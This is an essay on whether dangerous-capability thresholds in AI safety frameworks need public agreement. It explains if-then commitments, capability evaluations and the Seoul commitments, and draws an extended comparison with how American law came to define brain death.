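# Do dangerous-capability thresholds for AI need public agreement?

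## What capability thresholds are and what the dispute is about

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which an AI developer or a government treats a model as needing stronger safeguards. The ability might be breaking into computer networks, doing AI research without human help, or advising someone who wants to build a weapon. Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on severe risks that states which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year.

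These documents change often, so any threshold in them belongs to a particular version and date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary and as a "living document", had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. A month later, OpenAI was rewriting its own framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

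Tests can show what a model is able to do. Whether that ability is dangerous, and how much risk is worth accepting for the model's other abilities, seems to be a different kind of question, and people disagree about who should answer it. Some think companies and experts can set the thresholds if the testing is good enough. Others think the people who would suffer the harm must first agree on what counts as too dangerous.

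### How a safety framework works

Frameworks follow the conditional form that Karnofsky (2024) describes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His worked example is a model that coaches a beginner through making a chemical or biological weapon. The biological case alone is enough to illustrate each step.

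A framework begins with a threat, described as a chain of events. Very few of the people trained to make a dangerous pathogen on a modest budget want to, and others who might want to lack the skill. An expert might make up for that lack by coaching one of them remotely, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. A model that could do the same would give every determined user such a coach. Karnofsky treats this as a hypothesis. It also depends on facts outside AI, such as whether DNA synthesis is controlled tightly enough to stop even a well-coached beginner.

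The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He describes someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. He gives more than 10 percent as an example of a substantial chance, but doesn't specify how much damage is catastrophic. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a similar threshold at significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

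To find out how close a model is to a threshold, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, or help a person do, in a dangerous field. The ideal evaluation would give one group of beginners the model, basic equipment and the internet, give a second group everything except the model, ask both to make and release a weapon, and compare how many succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks that copy the hardest stages with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play a future model over chat, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The cheapest substitute, and the most common in 2024, was a simple test such as a set of questions about biology and chemistry.

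Because a question test is easier than the real task, a model that does badly on it is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that a model is one. Scores can also be too low if the testers prompted the model poorly or withheld useful tools, or too high if the model memorised the answers. Developers can allow for some of this by leaving a buffer, so that safeguards start when evaluations put a model near the threshold, before anyone has shown that the model has crossed it.

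Karnofsky's version requires two kinds of safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. The first safeguard depends on the second, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot manage both should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic applied protections of this sort to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A developer can also apply the rule at points other than release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model passes from research to use by employees,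 and another before it reaches the public.

All this binds the developer but leaves largely open which users may have the capability. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need help that the safeguards keep from a beginner. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access to address this.

If-then commitments are appealing partly because people can adopt them without agreeing on much. Karnofsky argues that people can accept the same commitment even if they disagree about when, or whether, the weapons-adviser capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year would expect real safeguards soon, while someone who expects it never to arrive would expect little more than some testing. But both must agree that the capability would call for those safeguards if it arrived.

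### Capability, risk and compute

Developers and regulators use "threshold" for limits on three different quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts them by what each measures and what each is good for.

A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers can easily measure compute and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that a small model may have harmful abilities while a large one may have only benign ones. Koessler and her co-authors would use compute only as a first filter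 for choosing which models to examine more closely.

A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have them. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator regards a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For the biological example, a risk threshold might cap the increase in the yearly probability that somebody carries out a successful attack. Risk is what people care about, and in principle it is the right basis for decisions, but the estimates are too unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from and much depends on expert guesswork.

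Most frameworks use a model's capabilities as the trigger for safeguards, because they are closer to the harm than training compute is and easier to measure than the harm itself. But capabilities are still a loose proxy for harm, as some invented figures show. Suppose ten people with basic training try to make a biological weapon each year, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.1 a year, which means about one additional attack every 11 years. If controls on DNA synthesis stop nine in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded, the model adds only about one attack every 110 years. A capability evaluation would give the same result in both cases, because the model is the same. Neither the evaluation nor the arithmetic can determine whether the model's benefits to medicine justify one more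 attack every 110 years.

Koessler and colleagues want companies to work in the other direction. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. After that, it would rely mainly on the capability threshold. In 2024, the researchers found no company that appeared to have a clear risk limit. Companies seemed to focus on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and pay less attention to how likely that was.

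### The Seoul commitments

The shared commitment to set thresholds dates from 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

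The phrase "deemed intolerable" leaves open who decides what is intolerable. The companies will set the thresholds, and they *should* do so "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. That clause gives a person in Kenya or Brazil no sure way to influence the decision, although a pathogen would reach them as easily as a person in California. The companies should also supply "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon" and examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable.

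The companies mention the public later, under transparency. They promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, judging whether the framework is adequate and checking that the company keeps to it. A company that involved no member of the public could keep this promise by saying so.

Companies have complied unevenly with the duty to explain. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaigning group that grades AI companies on safety, observed that OpenAI had not set out how it defined its thresholds. Companies now face legal requirements as well as their own promise. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new requirements in California and the EU.

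According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments of 27 nations also agreed at the summit to develop shared risk thresholds and to decide together when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate safeguards.

### What "require" could mean

Few people who work on thresholds claim that setting them is purely technical. At the Paris summit that followed Seoul, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together experts from AI companies, governments and the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the participants acknowledged that setting a threshold means answering the question "how safe is safe enough?", which depends heavily on value judgements.

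Researchers and AI companies differ over whose judgement should count. Newman and colleagues, who work at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that private companies must not decide alone, and that government, academia and civil society must determine and oversee the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds, after a discussion of what society will accept. The Frontier Model Forum also sees a need for discussion, among "stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle", who need not include the general public. OpenAI's leaders went further on 30 November 2026, when they proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company believes society should decide how far that should be, though the proposal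 left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

None of these is quite societal consensus, which means broad agreement among the people affected rather than among experts or companies. Such agreement would be hard to get. Koessler and her co-authors concede that deciding how much risk is acceptable is difficult even for one person, and harder for a whole society. They add that companies already make this decision implicitly whenever they develop or deploy a model, so it gets made even without agreement.

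The claim that thresholds require consensus can mean at least three things, and it may be true of one and false of another.

The claim that capability thresholds need public agreement can be a claim about meaning. A threshold that mentions "basic training" and a "catastrophic" weapon is of little use if one evaluator is thinking of a biology graduate and a hundred deaths, while another is thinking of a school-leaver and a million deaths. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. Consensus in this sense is agreement on how to apply the words. It is debatable whether a small group of specialists can supply that agreement, or whether "dangerous" has no settled meaning until a wider public gives it one.

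The claim that thresholds need public agreement can be about legitimacy, which is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, as distinct from making it correctly. A company that sets the biological threshold too high exposes people who never accepted the risk, and one that sets it too low denies researchers and patients something useful. Even if the threshold is in exactly the right place, people can still ask what entitled the company to choose it. In this sense, public agreement means the consent of those affected, or of someone with authority to act for them.

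The claim that thresholds need public agreement can also be about effectiveness. A threshold that one developer respects and its rival ignores does little to stop a would-be attacker, who can use the rival's model. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards. Karnofsky allows early voluntary commitments an escape clause if a developer outside them is close to building something more capable, but he thinks the scheme needs wide consensus and strong enforcement in the long run. Agreement among developers and the governments that can compel them matters most directly for making thresholds effective. Public agreement matters to the extent that governments will not act, or keep acting,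 without it.

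## Technical and social definitions: the example of death

Medicine has already had a long dispute over who may decide where a threshold lies. It began in the 1960s, after mechanical ventilators came into use. Before ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain usually failed within minutes of one another, so nobody needed to decide which of them determined death. On a ventilator, a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working could have a pulse and warm skin for days. Doctors could describe that patient's condition in detail, but they couldn't tell from this whether the patient was dead.

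American law has defined death since the early 1980s. Neurologists apply the definition routinely, much of the public misunderstands it, and an attempt to rewrite it stalled in 2023. In debating how to define death, philosophers and lawyers drew distinctions that also apply when a company calls an AI model "dangerous". Those distinctions are easier to learn from the example of death, because people have argued over it for more than fifty years.

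### Definition, criterion and test

In *On the definition and criterion of death* (1981), the neurologist James Bernat, the psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert distinguished the definition of death, its criterion and the tests for it, which people often confuse. The definition states what the word means, and they defined death as the permanent end of the functioning of the organism as a whole. The criterion is the observable condition that shows the definition applies, and they proposed only one, the total and irreversible loss of functioning of the whole brain. Tests are the procedures that check for that condition. If a machine is breathing for the patient, doctors must examine the brain itself. Otherwise the permanent loss of heartbeat and breathing is usually enough, because the brain can't survive it.

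In a later article, *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, Bernat, Culver and Gert warned against mistaking a test for a criterion. A criterion of death has to be present in every death and absent from every living person. Being flattened by a steamroller shows that a person is dead, but it isn't a criterion, because most people die without being flattened. The loss of a person's own heartbeat and breathing isn't a criterion either, because a man in an iron lung with a pacemaker has lost both and may still be able to talk. That loss is good evidence of death only when no machine has taken over, because it destroys the brain only in that case.

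Of the three levels, Bernat and his co-authors treat the definition as mainly a task for philosophy, the criterion as joint work for law and medicine, and the tests as purely medical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*. Capron and Kass (1972), in *Statutory Definition of the Standards for Determining Human Death*, had earlier distinguished four levels: a basic concept, general physiological standards, operational criteria, and specific tests. They advised lawmakers to write only the general physiological standards into law, since the other three levels are too abstract or too detailed for a statute. Bernat calls such a standard a criterion, and "criterion" has that meaning from here on.

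### Three accounts of death

Three accounts have competed since the 1960s, and they differ at every level.

| Account | Definition of death | Criterion | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain | The organism no longer functions as a whole | Irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain | Bedside examination of responsiveness, brainstem reflexes and the drive to breathe |
| Higher-brain | The person has lost what is essential to being a person | Irreversible loss of the capacity for consciousness | No validated test |
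| Circulatory | The body can no longer keep itself from decay | Irreversible end of circulation and breathing | Checks for pulse and breathing, followed by a wait of disputed length |

On the whole-brain account, a ventilator can make a dead patient look alive. The drive to breathe comes from the brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, but the heart can beat without the brain if the blood carries enough oxygen. By moving air in and out of the lungs, a ventilator can therefore sustain circulation after the whole brain has failed. Britain uses a similar criterion that concentrates on the brainstem, on which both consciousness and breathing depend, but British and American doctors carry out the same tests.

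The higher-brain account reclassifies a much larger group. Patients in a vegetative state breathe unaided, sleep and wake, and may gag or cough, but they show no awareness. The higher-brain account counts them as dead, although they are alive under the whole-brain account. Robert Veatch, its best-known advocate, defined death as losing whatever is "essentially significant to the nature of man", which he took to be consciousness. Bernat and colleagues asked how much brain damage would cause that loss, and whether severely demented patients would count as dead too. They also pointed out that "died" has the same sense in "my dog died last week" as it does for people, though nobody means that the dog lost its personhood.

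A more practical objection is that nobody can test for the condition reliably. Researchers have found hidden awareness in some patients whom doctors had thought vegetative. Bernat requires a criterion to be measurable and usable in a statute, as *Saving the debate* explains, and the higher-brain criterion is currently neither. No country has adopted the higher-brain definition in law. A person could accept Veatch's definition and still oppose a law based on it, for fear that a conscious person would be declared dead.

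The circulatory account is closest to what people have always been able to see. It also has religious support, including from some Orthodox Jews and Native Americans. But it is hard to say when the loss of circulation is irreversible. Surgeons who take organs from a donor whose heart has stopped usually wait about five minutes, and critics say doctors can often restart a heart after that. The account's strictest defenders would wait until the body begins to decompose, which would rule out most transplants.

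Three doctors who each held one of these accounts could agree about every reflex and scan of a vegetative patient and still disagree about whether the patient was dead. If a better test found signs of awareness, the higher-brain doctor might decide that the patient was alive, but the result would give the other two no reason to adopt the higher-brain definition.

### Biological fact or social choice

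If death is a biological fact, the public may help decide the law on death but not what death is. Bernat (2023) defends the view that death is a biological fact in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*. He argues that an organism's parts interact to produce functions that no part has alone and that hold the organism together. When the brain fails completely, these functions end and the organism dies in the same sense that a dog or a cat dies, even if machines keep many of its organs alive.

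The neurologist Alan Shewmon has collected evidence since the 1990s against the claim that the brain creates the body's unity. Bodies that meet the whole-brain criterion can heal wounds, fight infections and absorb nutrients if doctors keep supporting them. A few have grown, gone through puberty or carried a foetus. Shewmon concludes that the brain enhances this unity but doesn't create it. Some of Bernat's allies reply that these functions aren't integrative in the relevant sense. Others reply that an organism has died once it depends on machines for its unity. Both sides largely accept the observations and generally agree that death is the end of the organism as a whole. They disagree about what an organism is, and more observations of this kind can't settle that.

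The physician Robert Truog and the bioethicist Franklin Miller go further than Shewmon. They hold that an organism dies when the forces of decay irreversibly overtake its ability to resist them, and a brain-dead body on a ventilator can resist them for a long time. With Seema Shah, they have called brain death a "legal fiction". Truog and other co-authors describe what the bedside tests detect as "irreversible apneic unconsciousness", meaning that the patient will never wake or breathe unaided. They think this is enough for legal death but not for biological death. On this view, doctors may identify the condition correctly every time, but the law treats it as death for reasons that biology doesn't supply, so somebody has to be entitled to choose those reasons.

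The philosopher John Lizza uses decapitation to challenge both sides. Suppose machines keep a headless body breathing and its blood circulating. Almost everybody would judge that the person had died, which is a problem for anyone who equates human life with a body that maintains itself. This at first seems to support Bernat, who has likened brain death to a "physiological decapitation". But suppose machines kept the severed head conscious instead. Most people would say that the person was still alive, although a head is hardly an organism as a whole. Consciousness may then be what matters in both cases, which would support the higher-brain account that Lizza defends. The comparison with decapitation is also weaker if part of a patient's brain still works, as it often does.

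Veatch concluded that the question is moral. He argued that to ask whether somebody has died is to ask when others may stop treatment, take organs, hold a funeral, or pass on property. Critics answer that the importance of these consequences doesn't make death itself a moral matter, since gnats and clover die too. They seem right about the word "death" in general. But a legislature making law for patients on ventilators has to decide when those consequences should follow.

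Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for one correct line between life and death. Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody proposed different lines for different purposes, such as one for organ donation and another for life insurance. The usual objection is that families would have to get used to hearing that a relative is partly dead. Winston Chiong kept a single line but gave up on a strict definition. On his view, "death" covers a cluster of features, including unconsciousness, stillness, the lack of a heartbeat and decay, with no authoritative shortlist. He rules out criteria that have absurd results. The higher-brain criterion would count people who breathe and wake as dead, and the circulatory criterion could in principle count someone who is still conscious as dead. He thinks society may choose among the remaining criteria on practical grounds, and he chooses the whole-brain criterion.

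Chiong's position explains why experts are necessary but not sufficient. An examination can show that a patient breathes, and that fact excludes some answers. It is less decisive than he hopes, because Veatch's supporters don't find it absurd to call a breathing but permanently unconscious patient dead. Other people would have to defeat that view in argument, since no instrument could refute it.

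### How American law settled the question

Doctors made the first influential proposal. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by an ad hoc committee of Harvard Medical School, offered irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death". The committee consisted of ten physicians, a lawyer, a historian of science and a theologian. It gave two practical reasons for the new criterion. Comatose patients with no prospect of recovery were a great burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and "obsolete criteria" could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplant.

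The tests required that the patient not respond even to intense pain, make no movement or attempt to breathe, including during three minutes without the respirator, and have no reflexes. A flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, would confirm the finding. Doctors were to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and exclude patients who were very cold or had taken sedatives. The committee held that judging whether a patient met these conditions was "solely a medical issue". It saw no need for a new statute unless great controversy arose and physicians couldn't agree.

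*Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* objects that the committee did not define death. The committee reasoned that an organ that will never work again is dead for all practical purposes, but that is as true of a kidney as of a brain, and people whose kidneys have failed are often alive. The committee also advised doctors to declare death before switching off the respirator, so that they wouldn't be switching it off on someone who was still legally alive. It would have had less reason to worry about the order if it had only been reporting a biological fact.

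Clinton (2025) recounts in *Defining Death Anew* how the courts soon had to deal with the gap between medical opinion and law. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a brain haemorrhage, about twenty hours after he reached hospital. His family, who had not consented, sued. In 1972 the court cleared the doctors, ruling that Tucker was already dead because of the state of his brain. It was the first American ruling of its kind. Kansas had passed the first statute recognising brain death in 1970, at the request of a university transplant programme. Henry Beecher, who had chaired the Harvard committee, opposed such laws because he feared that courts would cripple a field that was changing quickly.

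In 1972, Alexander Capron, a lawyer, and Leon Kass, a physician, argued for legislation on what death is, but they didn't want the decision to serve the interests of transplant surgeons, organ procurers or intensive-care managers. They thought a statute would leave doctors and sometimes judges to interpret the standard, but would limit them to choices "found acceptable by the public". The same year, the Task Force on Death and Dying (1972) described determining death as one of several new problems that were "fundamentally moral and political" as well as medical.

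Congress gave the matter to a public body, the President's Commission, with Capron as its executive director. Its report, *Defining Death* (1981), divided the work much as Capron and Kass had proposed. It said that the public, acting through legislatures, should set the general standard, and that doctors should develop the tests and apply them to patients. The commissioners' main reason was that the line between life and death affects criminal prosecution, inheritance, tax and mourning, none of which is a medical subject. Nobody had needed to ask who chose the medical standard while it matched ordinary opinion, but the choice became obvious once doctors adopted tests that lay people couldn't follow. The commissioners wrote that society as a whole must judge whether the technical standards conform to its "settled values". They noticed that hardly anyone disputed doctors' right to apply a standard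 already agreed on.

The commissioners preferred legislatures to courts because judges must wait for a lawsuit and can rule only on its facts. Neighbouring states might end up with slightly different rules, so that a patient who was legally alive in one state could be legally dead after being moved to another. Legislators could hold hearings and listen to religious groups, patients and doctors, much as the commissioners had done.

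They then recommended that each state adopt the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law supported by the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and the national body that drafts uniform state laws. Under the Act, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. Doctors must follow "accepted medical standards", which the Act doesn't list, so that the tests can improve without new legislation.

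The commissioners recommended a criterion that people could accept for different reasons, and did not try to get the country to agree on a definition. They disagreed with parts of every account they considered. People who held the higher-brain view would agree that a patient with no brain function at all was dead. Those who believed that the soul leaves the body at some other moment could keep that belief. The commissioners rejected the higher-brain criterion itself, partly because such a radical change would need "much greater consensus than now exists".

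It is unclear whether the whole-brain criterion had the overwhelming support of experts and the public that they described. Bernat and colleagues, who also supported the criterion, thought that most lay people still believed death came when the heart and breathing stopped. That belief may be why the Act kept the older criterion and put it first. Bernat and colleagues objected that the Act didn't explain how its two criteria were related, and they proposed a statute with the brain as the only criterion and two sets of tests. Canada's Law Reform Commission drafted something very similar in 1981, but only Manitoba adopted it. The vaguer American Act is now law in 37 states, by Clinton's count, and every state accepts a whole-brain criterion in some form.

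### "All functions" and the bedside tests

The Act's wording is stricter than the examination doctors carry out. They look for an injury that explains the patient's condition, rule out drugs and low body temperature as causes, and check that the patient is unresponsive, has no brainstem reflexes and makes no effort to breathe. These tests mostly detect whether a patient can move or breathe in response to something, and don't check every function of the brain.

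The best-known exception is the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. It helps release vasopressin, a hormone that stops the body from losing too much water. Part of its blood supply comes from outside the skull, so it can survive the swelling that cuts off blood to the rest of the brain. Bernat reports that up to half of the patients who pass all the accepted tests for brain death still release enough vasopressin to control their water balance. These patients meet the medical standard for death but are alive on a plain reading of the Act.

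Defenders have responded in several ways. The President's Commission had distinguished an organised function from mere activity in leftover cells, and some doctors class the hormone release as mere activity. That reading is strained, since the hormone regulates the whole body. The American Academy of Neurology considers the surviving function inconsequential. Others read "all functions" as meaning the brain as a whole, so only the critical functions count. But then somebody has to say which functions are critical, and why breathing is one of them while the control of water and hormones is not. That is a question about the definition, and doctors have been answering it at the bedside by deciding what to test.

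The word "irreversible" causes similar trouble. When the heart stops in a patient who has asked not to be resuscitated, the loss of circulation is permanent because nobody will intervene, even though a bypass machine might reverse it. Doctors declare death in such cases, and the declaration is correct partly because the patient refused treatment. Capron later told Bernat that the drafters had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent". The difference has also come up in court, where a prisoner whom doctors had revived after his heart stopped argued unsuccessfully that he had completed his life sentence.

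There is also some doubt about the accuracy of the diagnosis. The Academy says it knows of no patient who recovered any brain function after a doctor applied its guidelines properly. Robbins and Bernat (2020), in *What Should We Do About the Mismatch Between Legal Criteria for Death*, find this less reassuring than it sounds, because doctors almost always withdraw support after the diagnosis, which makes recovery impossible. A brain that is short of blood can also stop functioning temporarily while it can still be saved, and a single examination can't distinguish this from permanent loss.

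Robbins and Bernat consider stricter tests, a looser law, or an open admission that the tests only approximate the legal standard. Scanning blood flow to the brain in every case would bring practice closer to the Act. But scans are sometimes wrong, some hospitals can't do them, and fewer patients would qualify as organ donors. A looser law would match what doctors do, but legislators would have to choose which brain functions matter. Admitting the mismatch means accepting that some declarations of death will probably be wrong. Choosing among these options requires weighing certainty against the supply of organs, expense and candour, and neurologists have no special authority to make that choice.

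### Objectors and the wider public

The best-known American dispute concerned Jahi McMath, a girl whom doctors in California declared dead by brain criteria in 2013. Her family rejected the finding and had doctors continue to support her body. She reportedly began to menstruate, and a scan nine months after the injury reportedly showed some intact brain tissue. Doctors in New Jersey declared her dead again in 2018, this time because her circulation and breathing had stopped. Experts still argue over what her case shows about the tests for brain death. For nearly five years, her legal status depended on which state's law applied.

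New Jersey's religious exemption lets people put an objection to brain death in their medical record, and doctors must then wait for circulation and breathing to stop before declaring death. Nobody there can choose the higher-brain criterion, which counts permanent loss of consciousness as death. In Japan, circulatory death is the default, and a person may opt in to the brain criterion in order to donate organs. Both arrangements let a society use brain death without making every citizen accept it.

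Veatch and others would extend the choice, since reasonable people disagree about death for reasons that science can't resolve. Opponents reply that hospitals would have to treat two patients in the same condition differently, one as a ward patient and the other as an organ donor. Whether an attacker had committed murder or assault could depend on what the victim's family believed about brain death. These are serious problems if many people object. They look smaller given that doctors in the United States use brain criteria in under half of one percent of all deaths and about 2 percent of those in hospital, according to *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024).

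Few members of the public know the law on brain death. *What Does the Public Need to Know About Brain Death?* (Busl, 2020) reviews the evidence. In a survey of Ohio residents published in 2004, over 98 percent had heard of brain death, but only a third believed that a brain-dead person was legally dead. More than half classed a coma as death, although patients can wake from a coma. In a study published in 2003, only 28 percent of people whose relatives had been declared brain dead could define the term correctly. News coverage probably doesn't help. An analysis of articles from before 2016 found misinformation in 72 percent of them, and newspaper studies found that fewer than 4 percent of articles explained the term.

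These surveys are old, and the larger group came from one state. They also measure knowledge, not consent. Someone who can't define brain death may be content to leave the matter to doctors and legislators, or may object strongly on learning what the law permits. The Ohio answers fit either possibility, but they do rule out the idea that the Act has worked for forty years because the public understood its criterion and agreed to it.

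### The attempt to revise the Act

By 2020 the mismatch between the Act and the bedside tests had become a legal problem, because some judges had begun to question the diagnosis. Three authors proposed a revision in a medical journal that year, and BioEdge reported that 107 experts in medicine, law and philosophy opposed it. In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began its own review. Its committees agreed early on that the law should generally change where it differs from the best medical practice.

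The drafters couldn't derive the new law from that principle. One proposal would have replaced "all functions of the entire brain" with permanent coma and permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes. Most neurologists thought this merely described what they already tested. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* called it a "travesty", arguing that a person in a coma still has brain activity and is alive. Catholic bishops objected that it would replace whole-brain death with "partial brain death", according to Angelus News. The drafters also considered letting families who reject brain death refuse the declaration. The neurologist Ariane Lewis surveyed interested organisations and found, according to NYU Langone, that patient groups wanted doctors to get the family's consent before stopping ventilation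 after a declaration of death, while medical organisations opposed this.

The drafting committee, which had more than 100 observers, paused its work in 2023. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who were its chair, vice chair and reporter, explain that a broadly accepted definition would need more time and more "democratic deliberation". *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's history, attributes the failure to the biology. The original Act rested on the belief that a body soon dies once the brain no longer integrates it, but participants learned that biological life can continue for years afterwards. The two explanations are compatible, because the committee could have revised the definition to fit the new evidence if its members had agreed on what kind of life the law was meant to protect. They had not, so each correction to the wording looked to someone like a change in who counts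 as dead.

In December 2025 Clinton described the pause as indefinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which cites work from 2026, still gives the original Act as the American legal standard. Doctors therefore continue to declare death under wording that their own tests don't fully satisfy, and most of them seem untroubled. Bernat, who lectures on brain death to both neurologists and philosophers, finds that nearly all the neurologists accept it, while most of the philosophers criticise it. A neurologist at the bedside needs to know only whether the patient meets the accepted standard, and can usually establish that by examination, whether or not the family could define brain death. McMath's family asked whether a patient who met the standard was really dead, and more than forty years after the Act the drafters still had no answer that enough people would accept.

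## From the word "dangerous" to a test result

A doctor who diagnoses brain death takes the criterion from a statute and the tests from the medical profession. A developer that calls a model dangerous has usually chosen both the criterion and the tests itself, and has made several other decisions to get from the word "dangerous" to a test result. Better research could correct the decisions about facts, but it can only inform, not settle, those about what matters and how much.

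### The choices inside a threshold

A threshold for biological weapons involves at least six choices. The examples in the table are invented.

| Choice | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Deaths from a released pathogen, but not public panic | Mainly evaluative |
| How severe they must be | At least 1,000 deaths | Mainly evaluative |
| How likely they may be | At most one additional attack every 100 years | Mixed |
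| Which capability would produce them | Coaching a biology graduate through the laboratory work | Mainly factual |
| Which test shows the capability | Beginners' success at growing a harmless organism | Mixed |
| How much doubt to tolerate | Safeguards start at a 5 percent chance that the model has the capability | Mainly evaluative |

OpenAI changed which harms its safety framework covers in April 2025. The first version had a threshold for persuasion, but the revised one no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Under the new conditions, listed in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet these conditions. The blogger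 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but didn't think this excused the company. A test that measures how persuasive a model is can't show whether a slow loss of public trust belongs on the same list as an epidemic.

Deciding how much harm counts as severe also depends on values. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to many people. "Many" could mean fifty or fifty thousand. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

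Deciding whether a harm is too likely is only partly a factual question, because the likelihood can be estimated from facts but the acceptable limit can't. Companies still tend to state neither the estimate nor the limit, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Many rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, but they choose different baselines. Suppose a beginner has a 0.1 percent chance of making a weapon with the internet alone, 0.8 percent with a rival's model and 1 percent with the new model. The new model adds 0.9 percentage points to the first baseline and only 0.2 to the second. One of Anthropic's early, tentative thresholds required the risk from AI misuse to roughly equal the risk of misuse without AI, according to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*.

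Which capability would lead to the harm is mainly a factual question, though a hard one. Koessler and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to list every pathway from a general-purpose technology to harm. Choosing a test is partly factual too, since it depends on whether success with a harmless organism predicts success with a dangerous one. But somebody must also set the pass mark, and a strict mark produces different mistakes from a lenient one.

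Companies tend to describe how much doubt they will tolerate with words such as "sufficient". An earlier version of Anthropic's policy let the company deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A commentary on the change, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, still found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

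### How "dangerous" both describes and evaluates

Philosophers use Bernard Williams's term "thick concepts" for words like "kindness" and "courage", which both describe and evaluate. Calling somebody kind describes how she behaves and also expresses approval. Similarly, when people call a model dangerous, they describe what could follow from its use and judge that outcome bad enough to guard against. A skill in growing viruses that seems dangerous elsewhere might be welcome in a vaccine laboratory.

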